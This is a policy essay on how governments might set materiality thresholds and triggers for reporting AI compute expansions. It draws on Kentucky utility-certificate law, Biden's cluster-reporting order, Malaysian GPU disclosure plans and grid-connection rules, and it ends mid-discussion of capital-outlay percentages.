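# Thresholds and exemptions for reporting AI compute expansions

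## What a compute expansion is, and where the materiality tests come from

A compute expansion is an addition to the AI computing capacity that a company owns, rents or controls. Replacing old chips with faster ones counts too, because the same building may then provide several times as much computing capacity. Governments that want to track the growth of AI have reason to ask companies about these expansions, but companies make them all the time, and most are of little interest to anyone outside the company. A reporting rule therefore needs a materiality test to determine whether a change is important enough to report or review.

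Public-utility law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Electricity, gas, water and telephone companies build constantly, and Kentucky requires them to get permission for some projects but exempts ordinary ones. A drafter can take three tests from Kentucky's law: capital outlay (how much money a project commits), scale (how big it is) and duplication (whether existing capacity could do the job). Some rules and bills on chips and data centers use parts of these tests, but none is known to apply all three to AI compute. Using them this way is therefore an argument by analogy, and the analogy holds better in some places than in others.

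### What companies add

The basic unit is the chip, a processor specialized for AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. A cluster is a set of chips on one network that can work on a single job. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and permits, defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings that share a hardware owner or a facility operator and run AI hardware. As a rule of thumb, it counts buildings less than 10 km apart as neighboring. The buildings don't have to be networked together, so one data center can hold several clusters.

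Analysts often state a site's size as IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware alone. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks New Carlisle, which serves Anthropic and Amazon, as the largest site in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The IT power figures are estimates, and about 80 percent of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

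The parts of an expansion arrive at different times and may belong to different companies. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* follows one site in Memphis, Tennessee, from bare land to the second-largest data center in that ranking. The table gives the site's running totals, with its mix of newer Nvidia chips converted into the number of H100s (an older Nvidia chip) that would have the same computing power.

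| Date | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | IT power | Capital cost to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (land clearing) | 0 | – | – |
| October 2025 | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| February 2027 (projected) | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

A regulator could count this as one expansion or four, depending on the aggregation rule, the part of a reporting rule under which related projects, sites or companies count together. The physical boundary is also unclear, since some of the gas turbines that power the site are across the state line in Mississippi.

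SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, owns the chips and uses them, as do Anthropic and Cursor. The operator is the company that runs the data center, and the developer is the company that trains the AI model. SpaceXAI is both, while Anthropic is a developer that rents capacity. According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 2 and an older sister site. Bloomberg (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion. This was a compute expansion for Anthropic, although it built nothing. A rule that covered only construction would miss it, and a rule that counted both the building and the rental would count some chips twice.

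### Capacity and training runs

Capacity is a rate. Engineers measure it in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations that hardware can do each second. A training run, the computation that produces or further trains a model, is a quantity of work, and its size is a count of operations, in FLOP. The two relate as an engine's power relates to the distance a car has traveled. The formula that connects them is

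training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds.

In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) estimates the compute used for a small language model. The developer used 370,000 H100 chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran). Each H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, and the Commission assumes that the chips achieved half of that. The total is therefore 370,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s × 0.5, or roughly 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

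The third term is the least certain. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) reports that language-model training typically achieves between 20 and 60 percent of the peak. Chips fall short of it because they wait for data to move through memory and because some calculations must finish before others can start. A developer who knows the model's design can avoid this term by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. The paper still recommends the hardware formula for regulators, partly because it discloses less about how a developer builds its models. Neither method is exact, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent.

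Capacity limits what a developer could train in a given time, but a regulator can't tell from it what anyone is training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, using about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. By the formula, a cluster of that size running at 40 percent of peak needs around 67 days for the work. Colossus 2 at its June 2026 size could do the same work in about a day if all its chips could join in one job at the same efficiency. That may not be possible, because three companies share the site.

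A developer can also start a much larger training run without adding chips, by running it for longer or moving chips from other work. In its IPO filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the filing that serving customers took less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. Training, research and internal use took most of the rest. The company does not disclose how it decides the split. A duty to report new capacity and a duty to report large training runs will therefore catch different events, even at the same company.

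### Notice, report and review

A government can ask for notice, a report or a review, each more demanding than the last. To give notice, a company says that a project exists. A report gives details such as the project's cost, size and timetable. Under a review, the company must wait for a decision before it goes ahead.

The EU's AI Act required providers to notify the European Commission within two weeks if, on 2 August 2025, they had trained, were training or were planning to train a model in the Act's highest-risk class for the European market. This duty depends on the model, not on new computing capacity.

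Kentucky's procedural rules for utilities offer a good model for a report. A utility that seeks higher rates based on a forecast must give the start date, completion date, estimated cost by year and money spent so far for every project that makes up 5 percent or more of its annual construction budget. It reports smaller projects as one combined sum, so the regulator sees the whole program but reads details only on the large projects. A report can also replace a review. The Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Electronic Application of Union County Water District for a Declaratory Order* let a water district hit by a tornado rebuild without permission but required a cost breakdown every 45 days.

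Any review needs a rule for what happens if the regulator doesn't act. Kentucky treats inaction as approval in at least some cases. According to the heading of section 278.019 in the Kentucky Legislature's *Kentucky Revised Statutes*, a missed deadline counts as approval. A proposed takeover of a utility is also approved by default if the state's Public Service Commission doesn't act within 60 days, or within a further 60 days if it has shown good cause for more time.

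### The Kentucky exemption, clause by clause

The rule behind the three tests consists of a statute and a regulation. The statute, KRS 278.020 (FindLaw's text as of January 2025), forbids anyone to begin building utility plant without a certificate from the Public Service Commission that "public convenience and necessity" require it. It exempts, among other things, "ordinary extensions of existing systems in the usual course of business". The regulation supplies a general definition of an ordinary extension, which the statute lacks.

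That regulation is section 15(3) of the Kentucky Legislature's *807 KAR 5:001. Rules of procedure*. Under its conditions, the extension must not create wasteful duplication of plant, equipment, property or facilities, which roughly means capacity beyond need. It must not conflict with the certificates or service of other utilities in the area. It also must not cost so much that it materially affects the utility's finances, and the regulation's sentence ends with the words "or will not result in increased charges to its customers".

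The grammar of that last condition is poor, and the "or" allows two readings. Taken literally, an extension passes if it meets either half, so a project large enough to strain the utility's finances would be exempt as long as customers' bills stayed the same. On the other reading, either a material effect on finances or a rise in rates is enough to require a certificate. The Kentucky Public Service Commission adopted the second reading in a 2001 order, which it quotes in *Electronic Application of Kentucky Utilities Company and Louisville Gas and Electric Company* (2024). The second half of the condition has mattered little in practice, since the Commission says it has never withheld the exemption because of a rate increase where it found the outlay immaterial.

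Kentucky's legislature avoided this problem in a neighboring exemption for water districts. A district may extend a water line without a certificate if the project costs no more than $500,000, or if it creates no debt that needs the Commission's approval. The statute adds that "in either case" the district may not raise rates as a result. Anyone who adapts the Kentucky test for another field should use that wording instead of the "or" in section 15(3).

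In the 2024 order, the Kentucky Public Service Commission also explained how the conditions fit together. Two utilities had asked whether they could build a $32 million operations center and buy a share of an office building without certificates. The Commission called capital outlay the "determining element" in most cases. Conflicts between utilities seldom arise, because each has a settled territory. Duplication is also a condition, but the Commission must examine it before granting a certificate, so settling it at the exemption stage would require the proceeding that the exemption is meant to avoid. The Commission therefore assumed that the two projects were not wasteful and found them ordinary. It left the question of waste to any later case in which the utilities sought to recover the cost from customers.

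Section 15(3) does not mention physical size, which matters only through its effect on a project's cost relative to the builder's assets. The Commission compares the cost with the utility's net plant in service, the value of its existing equipment and buildings after depreciation. A cost above 10 percent of net plant is nearly always material, one close to 5 percent has generally been material in recent cases, and one below 1 percent is generally ordinary. There is no bright line between those marks. Whether a project needs permission can therefore depend on who builds it. Kentucky Utilities had about $7.4 billion of net plant in 2022, so a $10 million project would be little more than 0.1 percent of that. The same project would have exceeded 5 percent for Kenergy, an electric cooperative with $189 million of net plant in 2012.

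The statute contains one physical test. An electric transmission line of 138 kilovolts or more that is longer than one mile cannot be an ordinary extension, whatever it costs, unless it falls under a listed exception such as the replacement or upgrading of an existing line. This is the nearest Kentucky precedent for a scale test on AI compute. The threshold is the same for all utilities, regardless of their wealth.

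### The American District Telegraph case

A 1981 case in the Court of Appeals of Kentucky shows the weakness of a test that looks at one project at a time. In 1976 the telephone company South Central Bell had applied for higher rates, and two alarm companies that depended on its lines objected that it had been building without certificates. Howerton (1981) wrote for the court in *American District Telegraph Co. v. Utility Regulatory Commission* that Bell had spent just short of $1 billion on construction in eight years without obtaining one certificate. In the first five of those years it had spent about as much as its entire net investment in the state accumulated since 1900.

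Bell could do this because the Commission presumed that a project below 10 percent of a utility's net investment was immaterial, and applied that presumption to each project separately. Bell had a net value of around $1 billion, so it could have built any project below about $100 million without asking. Its program for the year at issue came to about $160 million, but yearly programs consisted of thousands of projects, and no single one exceeded 10 percent. The alarm companies argued that the regulation should apply to a statewide program as a whole.

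The objectors lost their appeal. The Commission had given them lists of every Bell project above $10,000 and asked whether they objected to any particular one, and the court affirmed mainly because they said no. It also thought a rate case was an awkward place to decide whether certificates were needed. Howerton conceded that the objectors had "made a strong case factually" but left it to the legislature to require the Commission to consider projects in groups. The judgment is therefore better evidence of how far a court will defer to a regulator than of whether the project-by-project method is sound.

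The method remained in use after the case. In the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *PSC Staff Opinion 2013-010* (2013), the staff reviewed Kenergy's four-year construction plan item by item and advised that every item was exempt, although the whole plan came to $43 million, nearly 23 percent of the cooperative's net plant. The 2024 order is somewhat stricter. The utilities' plan to leave a rented headquarters required both the office purchase and about $10 million of renovation elsewhere, so the Commission added the two costs before assessing whether they were material. In Kentucky, at least, projects that serve one purpose now count as one, but projects in a general program of growth are still counted separately. AI companies add capacity in stages and at several sites at once, so a rule for them would immediately face the pattern seen in Bell's case.

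### Which reasons carry over to AI compute

Kentucky's rule is meant largely to protect captive customers. A telephone subscriber in 1976 had one supplier, and that supplier was entitled to higher rates when its net investment rose. The alarm companies warned that a utility could raise its rates merely by spending money on plant that nobody needed. Requiring a certificate allows such spending to be stopped before it happens.

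AI developers have no such hold on their customers. No regulator sets their prices to guarantee a return on what they have built, and a customer who dislikes the price of one model can buy another. When a developer builds too much, its shareholders and lenders bear the loss first. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that margins may shrink as new hardware arrives ahead of the revenue to support it, which is the opposite of Bell's position. The condition about conflict with other utilities doesn't apply either, because AI companies have no exclusive territories. Wasteful duplication of AI compute is therefore not in itself the kind of public harm that Kentucky's rule guards against.

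Compute expansions can still affect captive customers indirectly, through their electricity bills, because a large data center may need new power lines and generation that someone has to pay for. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity markets in the US, ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic has pledged to pay for all the grid upgrades that its own data centers need but is still working out what to do about capacity it leases. The concern about bills is real, but it depends on how much power a data center draws and on local grid conditions. Electricity regulators also already have the power to address it, so it only weakly supports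 a separate duty to report computing capacity.

The other reason for the Kentucky rule is that it lets the public see large, hard-to-reverse investments early. The alarm companies complained that unless Bell applied for a certificate or for higher rates, they would never know what it was doing. This reason applies better to AI compute than the first. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on AI infrastructure over a decade, with about 80 percent of that sum either impossible to cancel or owed regardless of use. Its agreements with Google alone came to at least $111.1 billion on such terms. Anthropic could also spend up to $84.5 billion on its rental from Musk's company, but it can leave most of that deal on 90 days' notice.

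How hard an expansion is to reverse therefore depends more on the contract than on the chips, and a company can commit long before anything is visible. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Colossus 2 went from land clearing to a working cluster in under eight months. A government that waits for construction may learn of a project after the company has lost most of its freedom to change it. This is a reasonable argument for requiring notice, and a report on the largest commitments, but it does not justify review. Kentucky can refuse a certificate because customers would otherwise pay for the mistake, and a government that wants to delay an AI project needs to identify some other harm.

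## Deciding what the report is for and what event triggers it

A government that wants companies to report compute expansions should first decide how it will use the reports, because the purpose largely determines what should trigger one. Existing rules and bills serve four purposes: warning of dangerous training runs, enforcing export controls, planning the electricity supply, and limiting environmental and local harm. Each purpose calls for its own unit of measurement, and often for a different company to file. The purpose does less to determine the exact threshold. For electricity planning alone, US officials and lawmakers have proposed thresholds of 20, 50 and 100 megawatts.

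### Warning of dangerous training runs

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, contained the closest the United States has come to a general report on AI computing capacity. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect two sets of information. Companies developing powerful general-purpose models had to report their training plans, security measures and safety-test results. Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, even if it trained no models.

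The order left the definition of such a cluster to the Commerce Department but supplied an interim one. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, were connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and together had a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for training AI. The networking condition matters because chips that train one model together must exchange results constantly. Servers with slow links can have the same total capacity but be of little use for a large training run.

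At the H100's peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second is the capacity of about 101,000 chips. The order's interim threshold for models was 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A cluster exactly at the capacity threshold, running at 40 percent of its peak, would reach the higher of these figures in

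10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (0.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> per second) = 2.5 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds,

or about 29 days. The cluster threshold therefore roughly marked the ability to complete a reportable training run within a month. A cluster a quarter of that size could do the same work in under four months. Its owner would have had nothing to report, and the government would have depended on the developer to disclose the training run.

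Commerce began by sending out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, proposed to collect the information regularly. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) kept the figure of 10<sup>20</sup> but raised the networking speed to more than 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the single-data-center condition, so that several sites with fast enough links could count as one cluster. BIS told companies to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and to exclude sparsity, a chip feature that raises the advertised speed by skipping zeros, from the theoretical maximum. Without such instructions, two owners of identical hardware could report figures that differed by a factor of two or more.

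Companies would have filed every quarter. By 15 April, for example, a company would have had to email BIS about any plans to acquire a cluster above the threshold, or to conduct a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, by 15 October. BIS would have replied with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. After its large projects ended, it would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

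Combining a short notice with a longer report was sensible, but the longer report suited clusters badly. BIS had to ask about the training, ownership, security and testing of models, and about other risks under a general category. This list left out a cluster's location and computing power, which the executive order specifically required, though BIS could have asked about them anyway. The list's drafters seem to have been interested in clusters mainly as a sign of who might be training models.

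President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before Commerce had finalized the proposal. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the order still showed that governments can administer compute-based reporting, although nobody has tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to evade the requirement. Even the evidence that governments can administer such reporting is thin, because the quarterly system never began.

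The cluster report appears to have no federal replacement. Defense One (2026) links a June 2026 executive order on AI to concern about the hacking ability of new models such as Anthropic's Mythos, and the order led to a voluntary scheme for early access to models. Newer AI safety laws also apply to models, in several cases only those above a threshold of training compute. A company can therefore probably build a very large cluster in the United States without having to report it to the federal government as a cluster.

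### Enforcing export controls

Malaysia's planned disclosure duty has a different aim, which is to make sure that chips under US restrictions stay in the country. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs and later shipped them abroad. Data centers would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Companies applying to build a data center would also have to name its operator and location, as *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports.

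The minister later narrowed the plan to GPUs under US export controls. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the Digital Ministry expects to bring a data center bill to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it.

Johari has not announced a minimum size. A high minimum would defeat the purpose because smugglers can move chips in small lots, whereas the danger from a training run arises when someone brings a great many chips together. The US export rule of November 2026 has a minimum. The Vanguard USA (2026) puts it at the computing power of about 750 H100s, which is less than 1 percent of the cluster threshold in Biden's order.

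The data center's operator, the obvious company to file the report, may not have the information it needs. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Colocation operators, which rent out space and power for customers' own machines, may not know who ultimately uses the computing capacity. The ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. A reporting rule for export control therefore has to cover the tenant that owns the chips, or require operators to collect the information before they rent out space.

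### Planning the electricity supply

Electricity planners need to know how many megawatts a site will draw, where, and from what date, and have little use for a chip count. In October 2025 the US Secretary of Energy directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider common terms for connecting large loads to the interstate grid. FERC described these as generally loads above 20 megawatts and asked whether such customers should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. The request for comment, which came before any proposed rule, drew more than 3,500 pages of replies, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026).

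On 18 June 2026, FERC sent separate orders to the six regional grid operators instead of making the 20-megawatt line a national rule. The operators had 60 days to defend their existing terms or propose changes, and could ask for a delay. FERC let each operator define a large load for its own region, and the states kept control of siting, construction and retail supply. American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection* (2026) suggests that this narrower approach makes the orders harder for states to overturn in court.

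The grid operators filed their proposals with FERC on 16 November. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, wants to study requests from large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC must now decide whether to accept the proposals.

Idaho's House Bill 911, which had a start date of July 2026, goes further than a reporting rule by allowing a new load above 50 megawatts to receive electricity only under a contract that the state's utility commission has approved. Glosser (2026), in *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment*, explains that the contract must pass a "no harm" test and that the customer must pay its full share of the power plants and lines it needs. The customer also provides financial security in case the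 project shrinks or fails and leaves the utility with unrecovered costs. Of the data center rules discussed here, this one is closest in purpose to Kentucky's, because it protects other customers from paying for someone else's mistake. It is also hard to evade, because a large site cannot get grid power without the approved contract.

Congress has considered a higher threshold of 100 megawatts. H.R. 9340, which the House passed 417 to 3 in September 2026, would direct state regulators to consider making data centers above that size pay the full additional cost of their grid upgrades. Senate Democrats then blocked the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

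A White House order on data center permitting also uses a threshold of more than 100 megawatts of new AI load, but there the threshold helps define which projects the government wants to assist. A threshold's purpose affects how far a regulator can trust the figures companies report, because companies have reason to overstate their plans when a high number brings faster permits and to understate them when it brings obligations or charges.

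### Limiting environmental and local harm

A data center uses water and pollutes the air for as long as it runs, so operators should report these effects regularly. H.R. 9183, which Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced in June 2026, would require operators to report every year to the Environmental Protection Agency. The bill covers any facility or "connected group" that houses AI infrastructure and has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 megawatts. The agency would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information. It could fine an operator whose report was more than six months late, and the fine would depend on the size of the facility and the length of the delay.

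The bill is in committee, and Senator Ed Markey has introduced a Senate version, S. 4727. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, although the incoming Democratic majorities may well take them up again. A 2024 Senate bill would have made such reporting voluntary and had no size threshold.

The phrase "connected group" prevents an operator from dividing a large site into several facilities of 49 megawatts each. Anyone who borrows it should specify what connects the group. Power lines, data links and common ownership are all plausible, and the choice affects whether a campus shared by several companies counts as one group.

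Other proposals would make companies wait for a certificate. North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1579*, as introduced in 2025, would have extended the state's certificate of public convenience and necessity to data centers that consume 20 megawatts or more. Applicants would have had to list other data centers providing similar service in the area, a first step toward testing whether the new one would duplicate them. However, the bill's definition covered only data centers "owned by an investor-owned utility", so on a literal reading a technology company's own data center of any size would have needed no certificate.

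Senator Markey's 2026 discussion draft, on his Senate website, avoids this gap. Anyone proposing a data center with demand above 50 megawatts would need a certificate from the Federal Communications Commission before construction began. Facilities with the same owner in the same utility area would count together. The Commission would have to consider nine kinds of impact, including air quality, water, noise, energy costs and jobs, and would check every two years that the data center still complied. The draft sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, whereas Kentucky protects applicants in some cases by treating silence as approval. The draft also has no exemption for ordinary extensions.

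None of the nine impacts concerns what anyone might train at the site. A government could still use power-based filings to estimate computing capacity roughly. At Colossus 2 in June 2026, each megawatt of IT power supported about 1,175 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, the 50-megawatt threshold equals about 59,000 H100-equivalents, and the cluster threshold in Biden's order equals about 86 megawatts. The minimum in the November export rule would be well under one megawatt, so an electricity report would omit almost everything an export-control agency needs to see.

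The ratio also changes with each generation of chips, so under the power-based rules a replacement that added computing capacity but drew no more power would probably not trigger a new filing.

### Choosing the moment to file

A company expands its compute in steps, and a rule can require a report at any of them. The best step would be early enough for the government to act, late enough that most reported projects go ahead, and easy to check. No step meets all three conditions. The table compares five steps. Its last column is a rough judgment, because there seems to be no published count of how many projects fail at each step.

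| Moment | How early | How checkable | How often abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financing or long-term commitment | Often a year or more before use | Contracts and accounts, which may name no site or chips | Seldom, if withdrawal is expensive |
| Chip order | Usually months before use | Sellers' and customs records | Seldom once the order is firm, but chips can go elsewhere |
| Power contract | Often before construction | The utility's own records | Fairly often |
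| Switch-on | No warning | Power meters, satellite and heat images | Never |
| Start of training | No warning of the capacity, some warning of the model | Poor without the developer's or cloud provider's help | Unknown |

Financial commitments give the longest warning, as Anthropic's advance purchases show. But deciding when a commitment exists is difficult, because a company may sign a general agreement first and choose the sites and chips later. None of the data center rules and proposals described here uses a financial commitment as its trigger.

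The government can learn more from a chip order about what the new capacity could do. Few companies make advanced chips, so an agency could compare the buyer's report with the seller's. Orders for projects already under way also seem fairly dependable. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026), an analyst at RHB Investment Bank expects such orders in Malaysia to stay largely intact for six to 12 months despite the new US controls. But an order does not show where the chips end up. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that companies may install GPUs long after importing them, and that checking reliably would require taking physical inventories or tracking individual processors.

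Power contracts are easy to check because the utility is a party to them, but they are less reliable as forecasts. Glosser reports that companies have scaled back, delayed or canceled some data centers after a utility had committed to new infrastructure. Several governments are trying to make it expensive to reserve power and not use it. Idaho requires financial security, Malaysia plans to bill data centers for unused reservations, and Markey's draft would charge companies a fee to leave the queue for a grid connection. These measures would also make a notice based on the power contract more reliable. The notice would still not cover capacity that runs on a company's own generators, which matters because even a site as large as Colossus 2 has its own gas turbines.

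By the time a site switches on, its existence is hard to hide. Utilities meter its power, and Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data center by its heat. The number of chips inside is harder to determine. According to Tom's Hardware, an H100 is rated at 700 watts and Nvidia's newer B200 at 1,000, but neither necessarily draws that much in use, and the processors, storage and cooling around them vary from site to site. Power data also can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study that measures how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

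The start of training is the only one of these moments that concerns a particular model, and it is the hardest for outsiders to see. Cloud providers can help, because their billing records already include chip types, hours used and network layout. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using data such as power consumption and network traffic. No one has systematically tested the software on developers who disguise their work. Billing records don't cover developers that train on their own hardware, and no single provider can see all of a training run split among several. Because a developer may extend a run after it starts, a rule tied to this moment has to use the planned size and require an update if the plan grows.

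The 2024 BIS proposal would have required quarterly reports covering the next six months, so BIS did not have to choose a single triggering event. This would have worked reasonably well for Colossus 2, whose first phase was well above the capacity threshold. If that phase counted as one cluster, a notice due on 15 April 2025, about two months after land clearing began, would have covered it. But for capacity that Anthropic buys 12 to 18 months ahead, a quarterly notice could come six months to a year after the commitment.

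A rule for compute expansions could keep the quarterly calendar and require notice after the first binding commitment of money, chips or power. A commitment would be binding if the company stood to lose a substantial sum by withdrawing. The company would correct its figures when the capacity switched on, or send a one-line notice if it dropped the project. This design adapts the BIS proposal, and no government is known to have tried it. Large training runs on existing capacity would still need a separate trigger.

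### The case against a report

Companies have good reasons to keep their expansion plans private. A competitor that knows how much capacity a developer will have next year, and what kind, can guess a good deal about the developer's products. BIS described the information it wanted as "extremely sensitive". The Defense Production Act, the law behind the proposal, protects such information fairly strongly by forbidding the government to publish it unless the President decides that withholding it would harm the national defense.

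As Epoch AI's estimates show, a company can't hide the location and approximate size of a large site for long after construction begins. It can more easily keep its customers, mix of chips and planned uses private. An agency can therefore require a basic notice that gives the site, its approximate size and the company in control with little risk to trade secrets, but it should have to justify asking for more.

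Legal confidentiality does not prevent theft. Answers to the BIS questions would have shown who held the most valuable models and how they protected them, information a foreign intelligence service would want. Under the proposal, companies would have sent their first notices by ordinary email, and BIS asked for advice on how to collect and store the data. Similarly, Tan, the analyst at MBSB Research, thinks Malaysia's immediate priority should be a secure and confidential reporting channel. The best precaution is to collect less. Officials who need to know how a company protects its models could inspect the arrangements on site without keeping a detailed description.

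The burden of reporting is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. BIS estimated that its proposal would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The estimate may well be low, but even ten times as much work would cost a negligible amount compared with the $9.1 billion spent on the first phase of Colossus 2. The penalties were small too. Mayer Brown's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Proposal To Require Reporting* (2024) gives the maximum as a $10,000 fine or a year in prison, and only the prison term would worry a company of this size. The burden would be heavier under a low threshold, because smaller operators have fewer staff to do the work, and they would also have less to report.

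A threshold can also become too low as the industry grows. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. Ansari, who is more sympathetic to such rules, notes that the training compute of the largest models has doubled about every six months. In 2024 BIS expected to update its thresholds because of this growth. By June 2026 Colossus 2 alone had about 11 times the capacity in the proposal, so a fixed threshold would already have covered sites far from the frontier. This is a good reason to revise the threshold regularly, but it would justify abandoning the report only if agencies could not keep up.

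The hardest objection to answer is that the government may do nothing with what it learns. BIS said the information might show whether the government needed to stimulate model development, whether the armed forces could rely on the models, whether they were secure against cyberattack, and what an adversary might do with them. But the proposal did not commit BIS to any particular step when it learned of a new cluster. Mayer Brown expected the reports to alert BIS to activity that might justify further licensing controls, so companies had some reason to see reporting as the first stage of a larger system. In Idaho, the use is clear from the start because the commission must approve or reject the contract.

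A drafter can meet this objection by stating in the rule how the agency must use the notices. When a company reports a new cluster, the rule could require the agency to ask, within a fixed time, who will use the capacity and whether any of them plans a training run above the threshold for such runs. If none does, the agency would close the file. The agency could also publish each year how many notices it received and how many led to further questions. The reporting duty could expire after a few years unless the legislature decided those results justified keeping it.

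## Capital outlay as a test

The simplest way to decide which compute expansions a company must report is by cost. A drafter can set the threshold as a fixed sum, such as $1 billion, or as a share of the company's finances. Kentucky uses both. For AI compute, a fixed sum is better because a share would exempt most of what the largest companies build.

### Kentucky's percentages

Kentucky mostly measures a project's cost as a share of the value of the utility's existing plant. In *PSC Staff Opinion 2010-025* (2010), for example, the Kentucky Public Service Commission's staff compared a $200,000 pump station and water main with a water district's $11.1 million of plant, and called the 1.8 percent increase ordinary.

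The table lists this project with eight others. The most recent is a warehouse to replace a tobacco barn, from the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Electronic Application of South Kentucky Rural Electric Cooperative Corporation*, an order of May 2026. The most expensive is a wastewater system at a coal-fired power station, from the commission's *Electronic Application of Kentucky Utilities Company* (2020). Staff letters are only advice, while orders bind the utility.

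| Project | Cost | Share of plant | Ordinary? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations center, Kentucky Utilities | $32.1 million | 0.26% | Yes | Commission, 2024 |
| Warehouse, electric cooperative | $1.2 million | 0.5% | Yes | Commission, 2026 |
| Pump station, Pendleton County | $200,000 | 1.8% | Yes | Commission staff, 2010 |
| Wastewater system, Kentucky Utilities | $216.5 million | 3.1% | No | Commission, 2020 |
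| Water project, Jackson County | about $408,000 | 3.4% | Yes | Commission staff, 2005 |
| Gas project, Columbia Gas | – | 4.76% | No | Commission, 2021 |
| Two water projects, Breathitt County | $1.1 million | 7.9% | Yes | Commission staff, 2009 |
| Water mains, Jessamine County | $281,475 | 9.8% | No | Commission staff, 2005 |
| Water project, Peaks Mill | about $333,000 | 12.6% | No | Commission staff, 2005 |

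The results don't follow the percentages exactly. Breathitt's projects passed at 7.9 percent partly because state money paid for them. The staff also divided by gross plant, the value of the plant before depreciation, which gives a lower percentage than dividing by net plant. Their letter predates the Commission's stricter treatment of projects near 5 percent.

The test measures a project's cost as a share of the utility's existing plant, so Jessamine's $281,475 of water mains failed it, while an operations center costing more than 100 times as much passed. In 2024 the Kentucky Public Service Commission reasoned that the two utilities' finances would not materially suffer even if it later kept the cost of the new buildings out of customers' rates. For a utility regulator, a share of existing plant is a reasonable measure of that risk, but it is unrelated to what the new plant can do.

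Kentucky has also used fixed sums for both small and large projects. Jessamine's water mains needed no certificate anyway because of the legislature's $500,000 exemption for water districts. In 2020, Kentucky Utilities argued that its wastewater system needed no certificate because it cost less than 5 percent of net plant. The Commission replied that, until further notice, it would treat any project above $100 million, then about 1.4 percent of the company's net plant, as material for that company. The Commission had developed the relative test, but did not rely on it alone for one of its largest utilities. Fixed sums are also common elsewhere, including in federal rules on gas pipelines and state rules on hospitals.

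### How a share exempts the largest builders

Net plant would be a poor base for AI companies, because a developer that rents its capacity may have very little plant. Yearly capital spending is a more natural choice. Suppose a rule required a report on any expansion costing more than 2 percent of it. The threshold for a company that spends $150 billion a year would be

0.02 × $150 billion = $3 billion,

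so it could build a $3 billion cluster without telling anyone. A company that spends $1 billion a year would have to report anything above $20 million.

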